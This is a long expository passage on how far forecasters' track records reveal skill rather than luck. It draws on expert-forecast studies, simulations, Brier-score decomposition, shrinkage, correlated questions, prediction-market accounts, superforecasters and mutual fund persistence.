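Academics predicted the number of points much more accurately than online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the versions from least to most effective. An employer choosing an incentive may need only the ranking. The online workers tended to guess too low for every version, perhaps because the sliders on the survey form started at the left, and this made their errors larger without making their ranking worse.

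Averaging helped every group because people's errors partly cancel. If the true score is 1,900 and two people guess 1,750 and 2,050, each misses by 150, but their average is exactly right. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. About 37% of them beat the average on any single version, but they were usually different people each time. Averaging the forecasts of five randomly chosen academics cut the error from 169 points to 114, and averaging twenty cut it to 99. Someone who needs a forecast of this kind would gain far more from asking four more academics than from finding a more eminent one.

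Averaging cannot remove a mistake that most people share. The academics' average forecast was furthest off for a version that paid only one cent per thousand points. They predicted an average score of 1,657, but the actual average was 1,883.

DellaVigna and Pope's best predictor of accuracy was a very short track record: how close a forecaster came on just one of the 15 versions. That version paid four cents per hundred points, and the academics already knew the scores for no payment, one cent and ten cents, so a careful forecaster could work out roughly where the answer would lie. Online workers who came 100 points closer on this version were on average 31 points closer on each of the others. Among academics the gain was only about 10 points, and DellaVigna and Pope could not use this track record to pick out an especially accurate fifth of them.

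Rank may have been uninformative partly because all 208 academics had already been selected by graduate school and the academic job market. Academics may still forecast better than the public, even if senior academics forecast no better than junior ones. The task was also artificial, and most people spent only a few minutes on it. DellaVigna and Pope think experts might do better on subjects with more institutional detail, such as health insurance.

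### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts about politics and economics for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on these subjects. A typical question asked for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, as Jason Collins's *21 Expert Political judgment* explains. The *Journal of Accountancy* gives a total of 82,361 predictions, while Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), give about 28,000, roughly a third as many. The larger total probably counts each outcome as a separate prediction.

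Tetlock's experts did slightly better than someone who gave each of the three outcomes the same probability, and clearly better than Berkeley undergraduates. But they did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models beat everyone. Neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made an expert noticeably more accurate. Gardner and Tetlock estimate that doctorates, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes add close to nothing to the predictive value of what an attentive reader of good newspapers knows.

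Overconfidence helps explain why such knowledgeable people scored so badly. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened only about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster like this gets the same Brier score as someone who always says 50%. Favouring the outcome that happens 70% of the time improves the score, but overstating its probability as 90% worsens the score by the same amount.

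The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", where the chimps are random guessers. The GDP question shows how the second part could be true. Whoever chose its three ranges already knew roughly how fast economies grow, and a guesser who divides the probability equally among them benefits from that knowledge. Experts might have had a larger lead on open questions, or on routine ones to which their field has a settled answer. Tetlock's result is about difficult political and economic forecasts, so it doesn't show that experts know little about their subjects.

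Forecasters' accuracy did vary with how they thought. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two types of thinker. "Hedgehogs" explained most things with one big idea and often called events certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many ideas and were more willing to say "maybe". The foxes did better, though not by a wide margin, and the hedgehogs did worse than if they had given every outcome the same probability. When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, given what they had said earlier, while hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19%.

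Journalists tended to prefer the worse forecasters. Tetlock imagines a television producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia, which makes better television, and one who explains why the government will probably survive. In Tetlock's data, experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less often in the limelight (0.28). He thinks the influence runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

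Popular accounts made this finding sound stronger than it was. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* quotes a review by Louis Menand suggesting that better-known experts are likely to make less reliable guesses. Tetlock himself, quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise*, said that experts in demand were "more overconfident" than their obscure colleagues. Overconfidence usually lowers a forecaster's score, but it is only one part of accuracy, and a correlation of 0.28 is weak enough that many famous experts could be foxes and many obscure ones hedgehogs. Still, frequent television appearances are no reason to expect better forecasts.

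### Confidence as a signal

Trusting the more confident of two advisers can be reasonable. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes the work of the psychologist Don Moore, who accepts that confidence and knowledge often go together. For instance, people asked to estimate a quantity give narrower ranges on subjects they know better. But the more confident side may not be the more knowledgeable one in political disputes such as the one over global warming, where scientists stress what is uncertain and lose out to campaigners with a simpler message.

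Confidence can be a better guide to accuracy in some groups than in others. DellaVigna and Pope asked forecasters how many of their 15 predictions would fall within 100 points of the truth. For each extra prediction that forecasters expected to get right, their average error was about 5 points smaller among online workers and about 4 points smaller among students. There was no clear relationship among academics, the group a layperson would be most likely to consult.

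People differ in how they judge confident forecasters. The experiments in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did poorly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert. This difference disappeared when the situation left little uncertainty, so that high confidence was reasonable.

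People also saw more expertise in forecasters whose confidence varied from one forecast to the next. This is partly sensible, because a weather forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones must vary their forecasts rather than say "30%" every morning. But anyone can vary their confidence at random, so a listener still needs to know what happened after each forecast.

Someone who keeps count can expose overconfidence fairly quickly. If a forecaster calls twenty events 90% likely, about two should fail to happen. For Tetlock's experts, about six would have failed to happen. If the events really were 90% likely, there would be six or more failures only about 1% of the time. Television viewers rarely keep count, so an overconfident pundit can keep sounding knowledgeable for years.

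### When everyone can see every record

In *Track Records*, Huang uses a computer simulation to argue that publishing everyone's track record might not make reputation match competence, even if the records are complete and nobody misreads them.

The simulated scientists, or agents, try to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. They know that the true frequency is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and each agent assigns a probability to each possibility. In every round, an agent does the following:

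1. It tosses the coin once and updates its probabilities using Bayes' theorem, with some random error. Some agents make larger errors than others.
2. It ranks all the agents by track record and averages the opinions of those at the top. The choosiest agents listen only to the top 5%, and the most open-minded listen to the top half.
3. It combines the two results into a new opinion: c × (its own updated probabilities) + (1 − c) × (the average of the others' probabilities).

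The number c varies from agent to agent, from 0 for an agent that only copies to 1 for an agent that works alone. Agents hear one another's opinions but never see one another's tosses.

An agent's track record is its average Brier score for predicting the next toss. An agent who thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4 will predict heads with probability 0.3. All agents can see each other's average scores. An agent's reputation depends on how many others listen to it, and listeners who are good at picking respected agents count for more.

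Huang first ran the simulation with agents who noted which of them had the best records but did not let this affect their opinions about the coin. Reputation had little to do with accuracy at first, but the two soon became correlated, increasingly so as the records lengthened. In this version, a layperson could have asked the most respected agent.

When the agents began to learn from those with the best records, their opinions became less accurate on average than when they worked alone. Reputation also became a much poorer guide to accuracy. These results are averages over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, and longer runs gave similar results.

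The trouble starts in the first few rounds, when a good record is mostly luck. Suppose the coin's true frequency of heads is 0.6 and there are 30 agents. About four of them will get heads on each of their first four tosses. If such an agent began with no opinion, worked alone and updated without error, it would now expect heads about 90% of the time, far above the true 60%. Yet its average score would be 0.09 (lower is better), because it had expected more heads after each toss and kept getting them. An agent who knew the true frequency from the start could expect a score of only 0.24. The run of heads that misled the lucky agent also put it near the top of the ranking, where others would start to copy it.

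Longer records would normally correct this, but by then the agents hold such similar opinions that their predictions are too close for the scores to separate them. Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two agents who put the figure at 0.70 and 0.72. Their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.72 − 0.70)² = 0.0004, far less than the chance variation from toss to toss. It would take about 8,400 tosses for the expected gap between their average scores to reach twice its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that gap. If the second agent believed 0.50 instead, about 84 tosses would be enough.

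In such a group, it no longer matters much which agent a layperson asks, since they all believe nearly the same thing. The bigger problem is that the whole group is less accurate than it could have been. A layperson might also take the wide agreement among agents with good records as strong evidence, although much of it comes from copying a few early leaders.

To check this explanation, Huang made the agents ignore one another until the 51st round, when their records were long enough to be a reasonable guide to accuracy. Average accuracy improved greatly once the agents started listening to those with the best records. Reputation matched accuracy as well as it had when everyone worked alone, but only briefly. The agents' opinions then converged, which again made their records less useful for identifying the most accurate agents.

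Huang also tried having half of the agents choose at random whom to listen to. This weakened the early leaders' influence and helped somewhat, but much less than waiting did, because the random choosers often listened to agents with poor records.

Neither remedy is easy to apply in real research. Experiments can be too expensive or too slow for anyone to wait for fifty results, and a scientist who ignores a prominent finding may have trouble publishing. Listening to people with poor records may help the field, but each scientist does better by listening to people with good ones. Huang suggests something similar may have happened in psychology, where early studies of priming (the idea that slight cues can change people's behaviour) became influential before other researchers failed to replicate some of them. Huang admits the parallel is imperfect, and journals' tendency to publish striking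 positive results also played a part.

A model by Bruner and Holman, which Huang describes, has a better outcome. Its agents also estimate a proportion, using their own observations and the opinions of others. An agent whose estimate is accurate becomes somewhat more likely to consult the same agents again. Over time the most reliable agents come to rely on their own observations, and the unreliable agents learn to consult the reliable ones.

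Huang gives three reasons for the difference. Bruner and Holman's agents learn slowly, so they consult one another almost at random for a long time before anyone becomes influential. They also find out only how the agents they consulted did, so the whole group does not learn of a lucky start at once. Finally, unlike Huang's agents, they can change how many others they listen to. They probably also get better feedback, because they learn the true answer after each round, while Huang's agents see only one more toss of the coin. Huang expects real scientists to fall between the two models, since they can adjust how many colleagues they listen to but seldom rely entirely on others or on themselves.

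## How much of a track record is luck?

Huang's agents went wrong because they mistook a few lucky tosses for competence. Luck is less likely to produce a long record of success than a short one, but in a field where skill is rare, even a perfect record may be weak evidence of skill.

### Ten correct answers in a row

Suppose 1% of the advisers in a field are skilled and answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. The other 99% guess, and are right half the time. A layperson picks an adviser at random and learns that the adviser's last ten answers were all correct. A skilled adviser has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of doing this, about 10.7%, while a guesser has a 0.5¹⁰ chance, about 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 110. The odds that the adviser is skilled were 1 to 99 before the layperson saw the record, and are now about 110 to 99, a probability of about 53%.

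A perfect record is about as likely to come from a guesser as from a skilled adviser, because there are so many more guessers. Each guesser has less than one chance in a thousand of getting ten answers right. But among 1,000 advisers, about one of the 990 guessers should have a perfect record, and so should about one of the ten skilled advisers. Even if all 1,000 were flipping coins, the chance that at least one of them got all ten right would be 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%.

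The answer depends heavily on how common skill is. If 10% of the advisers were skilled, the same ten answers would raise the probability to 92%. A longer record helps too, since twenty correct answers in a row would raise it from 1% to 99%. Mistakes lower the probability sharply. A skilled adviser gets eight out of ten answers right on average, but that record raises the probability from 1% to only about 6%.

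Aldous (2019) points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that counting correct answers also throws away information. An adviser who gave an event a 51% chance gets the same credit as one who gave it 99%. Brier scores distinguish the two, and one can work out how much of a Brier score comes from luck.

### Splitting a Brier score

The expected Brier score for a forecast q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the event's true probability. The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Even someone who always states the true probability expects to score 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.09 on an event with a 90% chance. The second term is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, and only this term reflects skill.

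Nobody can observe the true probability that a particular politician will be re-elected, and some people doubt that there is one. But we can compare two forecasters who answer the same questions, because irreducible uncertainty affects both scores equally and cancels out. On average, the difference between their scores is the difference between their squared errors, measured against the true probabilities.

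Because the score squares errors, moderate errors add little to it. Being off by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score, and being off by 5 points adds only 0.0025. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) finds the same pattern in betting. In one of its models, two friends disagree about an event's probability and bet at odds halfway between their estimates, staking more when they disagree more. The more accurate friend wins money on average, in proportion to the difference between their squared errors. Aldous and Bruss exclude rare events with huge consequences, for which a small error in the probability can lead to large losses.

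The actual score on a question also depends on what happens. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, separates out this effect. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The split is then

(x − q)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (x − p)(1 − 2q).

The last term is luck. It averages zero over many questions, but on any one question it can be much larger than the squared error. Its size depends on how far the forecast is from 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% gets the same score whether or not the event happens, so luck plays no part. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

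### A perfect forecaster can lose

MacKay's example uses events that all have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 0.25. A rival is always 10 percentage points off, saying 40% or 60%, and expects to score 0.26. On a single question, the rival scores either 0.16 or 0.36, so the standard deviation of the score (the typical size of the chance variation) is 0.1, ten times the 0.01 penalty for the error.

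Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation by √n. After 100 questions it is 0.01, the same as the penalty, so the rival needs at least one standard deviation of luck to win, which happens about 16% of the time. After 400 questions the standard deviation is 0.005, and the rival needs at least two standard deviations of luck, which happens about 2% of the time.

Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. For events like these, a forecaster who is always off by an amount e has an expected penalty of e² per question, with a standard deviation of e. The expected total penalty equals the standard deviation of the total after 1/e² questions, which is 25 questions for an error of 20 points, 100 for 10 points and 400 for 5 points.

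The results are similar when true probabilities vary. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulated tournaments with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a different proper scoring rule. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. A forecaster with twice as much noise still won about 8% of them.

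One reader asked whether a difference that 100 questions cannot reveal matters. The writer replied that a consistent 10-point error does. Both have a point, because someone who needs advice on a single decision loses little by choosing the slightly worse forecaster, but an insurer that prices thousands of policies would pay for the error every time.

### Who really won the World Cup tournament?

Since nobody knows the true probabilities, MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two forecasters directly. Suppose they state q and r for the same event. The difference between their scores is

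(x − q)² − (x − r)² = (r − q)(2x − q − r).

Only x is random here, and its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the standard deviation of the difference is at most the gap between q and r. If the typical gap (the root mean square) over N questions is δ, the difference between the forecasters' average scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. A lead of more than twice this is hard to attribute to luck. For two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1, that means a lead of more than 0.02 after 100 questions. If their forecasts are more alike, a smaller lead is enough, because the same outcomes help or hurt them both.

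MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won the department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup. Contestants gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each of 64 matches. Lower scores were better, and giving each result a one-third chance would have scored 0.333. MacKay's average score was 0.298. The runner-up, who had copied the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds, was only 0.002 behind.

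MacKay suggests that in a tournament of this size, a winner who leads by more than about 0.02 is almost certainly the best forecaster. The actual margin was 0.002, so MacKay concludes that the winner was probably lucky. If the two contestants' probabilities typically differed by 0.1, a lead that small would take about 10,000 matches, or 156 such World Cups, to reach two standard deviations. MacKay thinks the leading forecasters' ranks were reliable only to within three to five places.

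### Why the winner may not be among the best

MacKay's rule works best for two forecasters chosen in advance. The winner of a large tournament is whoever had the best combination of skill and luck, and among hundreds of contestants someone has probably been very lucky.

Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points stated a probability that was randomly either 10 points too high or too low on each question.

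In one-on-one comparisons, the better forecaster usually won. Someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and a perfect forecaster beat someone with an error of 10 points 87% of the time. But the overall winner most often ranked only about 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never came first.

This happens because the best forecasters all state nearly the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score and together have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone. Contestants with errors of around 10 points score worse on average, but there are many of them and they disagree with one another, so a few will by chance have erred toward the actual outcome on most questions.

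Aldous compares forecasters to people shooting at red targets while a judge measures how close they land to invisible blue targets nearby. The best shooters all land close to the red targets, so they get similar scores. Some of the worse shooters will, by chance, miss towards the blue targets and win.

The effect is easiest to calculate when every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster's total score over 100 questions is then exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and someone who says 30% or 70% has an expected score of 29, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. In a field of 300, a few contestants should, by luck, do about three standard deviations better than their expected score. Aldous therefore expects a winning score of around 23, which the perfect forecaster cannot get.

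The tournament still filters out the bad forecasters. The 100th most accurate contestant has an error of 10 points, which adds a penalty of only 0.01 per question, while the worst contestant's error adds 0.09. Someone who hires the winner will probably get a good forecaster, though not the best one available.

The paradox also depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave the best contestant an error of 15 points and the worst 45, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, but the very best still won less often than one would expect.

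Aldous admits that two of the assumptions are unrealistic. One is that contestants have no general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. When half of them always erred upwards and the other half downwards, near-perfect forecasters tended to win if the number of events that happened was close to the expected number, but biased contestants could win if it was unusually high or low.

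The other assumption, which Aldous considers more serious, is that contestants make their errors independently. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. This probably weakens the paradox, because 300 people with similar errors have fewer chances to be lucky in different ways. Real tournaments seem to identify some lasting skill. The Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments that Tetlock helped run, named its most accurate participants superforecasters. Roughly 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

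The organisers of a forecasting competition may want to be fairly sure of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within ε of the best among n contestants. For small ε, *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that they need at least a constant times log(n)/ε² questions. Halving ε quadruples this minimum, while going from 300 contestants to 90,000 only doubles it, so a large field is less of an obstacle than small differences in skill.

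Rankings of real forecasters are just as uncertain near the top. In spring 2026, 173 AI forecasting systems competed on 297 questions in a Metaculus tournament that scored each system by how much better it did than the others. The winner averaged 18.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.2 to 22.6. The tenth-place system averaged 13.9, with an interval from 9.2 to 18.6, which overlaps the winner's.

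Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Their averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3, and again all their intervals overlapped. They may still have differed in skill. Forecasters who answer the same questions share some of their luck, so a direct comparison like MacKay's might tell them apart. But Metaculus warns that the more individuals it ranks, the more likely luck is to put one of them in the wrong place.

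### Moving a record towards the average

A forecaster at the top of a table probably has above-average skill and has also had above-average luck. The skill should carry over to the next set of questions, but there is no reason to expect the luck to, so the next result will tend to be closer to the average. This effect, called regression to the mean, also means that forecasters at the bottom tend to improve, and it occurs even if none of the forecasters have changed.

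Someone estimating a forecaster's skill can allow for this in advance by shrinkage, which means moving the observed score part of the way towards the group average. To work out how far, let s be the difference between a forecaster's long-run score and the group average. Over n questions we observe s + e, where e is luck. Across the group, s has variance S (the skill variance) and e has variance V/n, where V is the variance of luck on one question.

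We estimate s by multiplying the observed difference by a weight w between 0 and 1. The estimate is then wrong by w(s + e) − s = we − (1 − w)s. If luck is unrelated to skill, the average squared error of the estimate is

w² × V/n + (1 − w)² × S.

A large weight lets in too much luck, and a small one ignores too much skill. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best compromise:

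w = S / (S + V/n).

Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 0.01 across the group, about as much as a steady error of 10 points worsens a score, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each question, as in MacKay's example. Then S = 0.0001 and V = 0.01. The table shows what to conclude about a forecaster who scored 0.18 in a group that averages 0.20.

| Resolved questions | Standard deviation of luck in the average score | Weight on the record | Estimate of the forecaster's long-run score |
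|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.184 |

After 25 questions, four-fifths of the forecaster's apparent advantage is probably luck. After 400, only a fifth of it is.

Anyone with the whole group's scores can estimate the skill variance, S. The variance of the observed averages should be S + V/n, so subtracting V/n leaves S. If the scores are no more spread out than luck alone would make them, the best weight is zero and the ranking is probably noise. Another way is to split the questions into two separate sets of n and score everyone on both. The expected correlation between the two sets of scores is w.

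Shrinkage also corrects the unfair advantage of short records. In the Metaculus tournament, a system with 51 scored questions had an average that would have put it in the top five, but Metaculus ranked systems by total score, which put it 41st. Ranking by total rewards systems for answering more questions, but penalises a good system that joined late. Shrinkage would move the 51-question system's average further towards the middle than the averages of systems with 297 questions, without counting the missing questions against it.

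The estimate depends on which group the forecaster belongs to. A doctor's record should be adjusted towards the average for similar doctors, which a layperson may not know. The formula also works best if skill roughly follows a bell curve. When nearly everyone is guessing and a few people are very good, as in the example of the ten correct answers, it is better to calculate the probability of skill directly.

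### When many questions are really one

All these calculations assume that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next. An investor who buys shares in 50 companies just before the whole market rises may have 45 successes, but most of them could come from a single correct guess about the market.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple case. If m events come in blocks of b, and all the events in a block have the same outcome, there are really only m/b events. By the table above, 400 questions would deserve a weight of 0.5 if they came in blocks of four, and only 0.2 if they came in blocks of sixteen.

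Outcomes are usually less closely linked than this. If luck on any two questions has a correlation of ρ, n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the investor's 50 purchases count as about 3.2 independent ones. Making 1,000 purchases would only raise this to 3.3, because the number can't exceed 1/ρ.

A longer record can even make the wrong forecaster look better. In another example from Frongillo and colleagues, a set of events either all have a 25% chance or all have a 75% chance, and both cases are equally likely. Nobody can know in advance which case holds, so the correct forecast for each event is 50%, which scores 0.25. One contestant says 25% for every event and another says 75%. The one who guessed right can expect to score 0.19, and the other 0.44. As more questions of this kind are added, it becomes almost certain that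 one of these two will beat the forecaster who correctly said 50%.

Luck can have a large effect on a track record when many of the predictions depend on one event, such as an American election. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in September 2024 predicting events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A careful forecaster allows for both results. One who treats a particular result as certain, from conviction or as a gamble, may top the table if it happens but will do badly if it does not.

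Paleka and colleagues conclude that researchers who compare many language models in this way will probably overestimate the top scorer. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new starting date for each, so that any one election affects only one test.

Another remedy is to give linked questions less weight. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox by the end of 2024. The answers all depended partly on how widely the strain spread, so together the questions count as more than one question but fewer than 15.

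Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). A group of three then counts as 1.5 questions, and a group of 64 about whether each team will win a basketball championship counts as about six. Metaculus used its own judgement for questions that were more loosely related, and it accepts that reasonable people could choose other weights.

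The choice of question weights made a large difference to the rankings in a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting systems. One system rose from 13th to 6th because three of its worst forecasts were about geomagnetic storms, and the weights made those three count as 1.5 questions in total. Another fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus saw these moves as a sign of how much noise was left in the rankings, and said that forecasting tournaments contain far more noise than most people, including its own staff, would expect.

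### Skill and luck on a betting site

Roberto Gomez-Cram and three colleagues tried to separate skill from luck on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as elections and football matches. They had every trade made by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. The team replayed each account's history 10,000 times, keeping the same events, bet sizes, prices and timing, but choosing at random which side the account took. If the real profit was higher than in at least 95% of the replays, they called the account a skilled winner.

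They drew the random side once for each event, so that linked bets changed together. For example, someone who had bet on Trump to win the presidency and on Harris to lose it would get both bets right or both wrong. Otherwise, one lucky guess about the election could have looked like several separate successes.

Of the Polymarket accounts, 3.14% were skilled winners and 29% were "lucky winners", which made money but no more than chance could explain. Nearly all the rest lost money. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram argues that the small informed group makes the site's prices accurate, and that the group's profits come from everyone else's losses.

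Making a profit was therefore weak evidence of skill. About nine in ten of the accounts that made money were lucky winners, and together they took about 69% of the site's total gains, according to Nechepurenko. Passing the test was stronger evidence. When Gomez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts on one set of events and tested them again on another, 44% of the skilled winners qualified a second time. If they had all been guessing, no more than about 5% would have done so.

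These labels are uncertain. About one guesser in twenty would pass a test at this level, so some of the winners labelled skilled were probably lucky. Some of those labelled lucky may also have had real skill but too few bets to show it, like the skilled adviser who gets eight answers out of ten. Nechepurenko points out that the test also does not show where an advantage comes from. A trader who is good at spotting mispriced basketball bets could pass it, and so could one who repeatedly trades on classified information.

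## Where do good records persist?

Forty-four percent of the skilled Polymarket winners qualified as skilled again on a second set of events. Researchers call this persistence, and they usually measure it by ranking people on one set of results and checking where they rank on the next. They treat it as a sign of skill because luck should not carry over.

A lack of persistence is harder to interpret. It may mean that nobody in the field has skill. But skilled people's results will also fall back toward the average if their records are too short, or if others respond to a good record in a way that removes the advantage behind it.

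### Forecasting tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, started a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. Five university-based groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project beat the others two years in a row. A typical question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

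Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made about 199 events over two years, and found that the same people tended to stay accurate. Some scholars consider world politics so unpredictable that a good forecast only means that events happened to match the forecaster's preconceptions. If they were right, accuracy in one year should not predict accuracy in the next. The consistently accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, thought for longer before answering, and updated their forecasts more often.

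Each year the project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65.

Selection alone would not produce both of these figures. If scores follow a bell curve and have a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% should still be there the following year. Most of the others would still score well above average, but some luckier people would overtake them.

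*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters showed no regression to the mean two years in a row. Something must therefore have improved their later forecasts enough to make up for the luck they had lost. The likely explanation is that the project also put them together in elite teams. The paper attributes their performance to ability, task-specific skills, motivation and better surroundings, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

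Experiments on the project's other participants confirm that surroundings matter. In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see what others believed, or to join a team of about 15 that discussed the questions on a website. It also assigned training at random. One course taught people to consider how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for wishful thinking. Mellers and colleagues report that this course and the teams each made forecasts more accurate.

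Elite teams probably helped superforecasters too, so someone who hires one superforecaster away from the team should expect somewhat less accurate forecasts than before. The project would have had to leave a random half of its best forecasters working alone to find out how much the teams helped.

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used two seasons of a later tournament run by the same agency. They compared each person's accuracy on the half of the questions that resolved first with their accuracy on the half that resolved later. Both halves fell within one season on one website, so circumstances were less likely to change between them.

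| | 2018 season | 2019 season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions in the season | 188 | 398 |
| Questions answered by the average forecaster | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between accuracy in the two halves | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

The ranges come from three ways of measuring accuracy. The paid workers' records were about four times as long as the volunteers', so their higher correlation doesn't show that their skill varied more. Under the shrinkage formula, if records of seven questions have a correlation of 0.36, records of 27 should have one of about 0.69. The observed figures are a little lower. The comparison is rough, since some volunteers answered far more questions than others, but it suggests that the volunteers' records were less consistent mainly because they were short.

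Before anyone has a record, an organiser can judge forecasters only by tests and background. Among the volunteers, intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, education, age and gender together explained 14% of the differences in accuracy. Past performance became the better predictor once 20 questions had resolved. After 80 questions, a model that used all of this information explained 57% of the differences in accuracy on the remaining questions.

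The measures of past performance included how active people had been. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts volunteers had made, including revisions, predicted their later accuracy better than their accuracy so far did. This was not true of the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts per session and so differed less in effort.

The scoring method also mattered. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so a plain average gives better scores to people who forecast late. The 57% came from a measure that adjusted for timing and for how well each question separated good forecasters from bad ones. With a simpler average, the model explained only 34%.

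Even so, knowing who was good improved the group's forecasts only modestly. On a Brier score running from 0 (best) to 2, the volunteers' unweighted average scored 0.271. Giving more weight to people with better records lowered this to about 0.24, as did weighting people by their test results and background alone. Among the paid workers, weighting by past accuracy lowered the score from 0.339 to about 0.324. Himmelstein and colleagues add that the questions were specialised and sometimes odd, so the results may differ in fields where forecasters know the subject well.

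### Fund managers

Fund managers usually have longer records than tournament forecasters, but their success doesn't last as well. Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) covers 1,892 US stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including funds that had closed. Leaving those out would have made managers look better, because funds tend to close after bad results. Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups each January by their return over the previous year. The top group beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points over the following year.

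Carhart traced most of this gap to causes other than skill. About 4.6 points came from the kinds of shares the funds held. Shares that have risen for a year tend to keep rising for a while, so a fund that happens to own last year's winners will often do well again even if its manager does nothing. Differences in fees explained another 0.7 points, and trading costs 1 point. The persistence that remained was clearest among the worst funds, which kept doing badly, so past returns were more useful for avoiding a bad fund than for finding a good one.

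S&P Dow Jones Indices published a simpler count in 2014. Of 2,862 US stock funds, only two had returns in the top quarter in each of the five years to March 2014. If rankings were random, we would expect 2,862 / 4⁵, or about 2.8.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French simulated 10,000 histories in which no manager had any skill, and compared them with what funds actually earned from 1984 to 2006. Each simulation drew the same months for every fund, so funds that had risen together in reality also rose together in the simulation. Few managers seemed skilled enough to cover their costs. But when Fama and French added the fees back, very good and very bad records were both more common than luck could explain. Some managers apparently had skill, though their investors benefited little from it.

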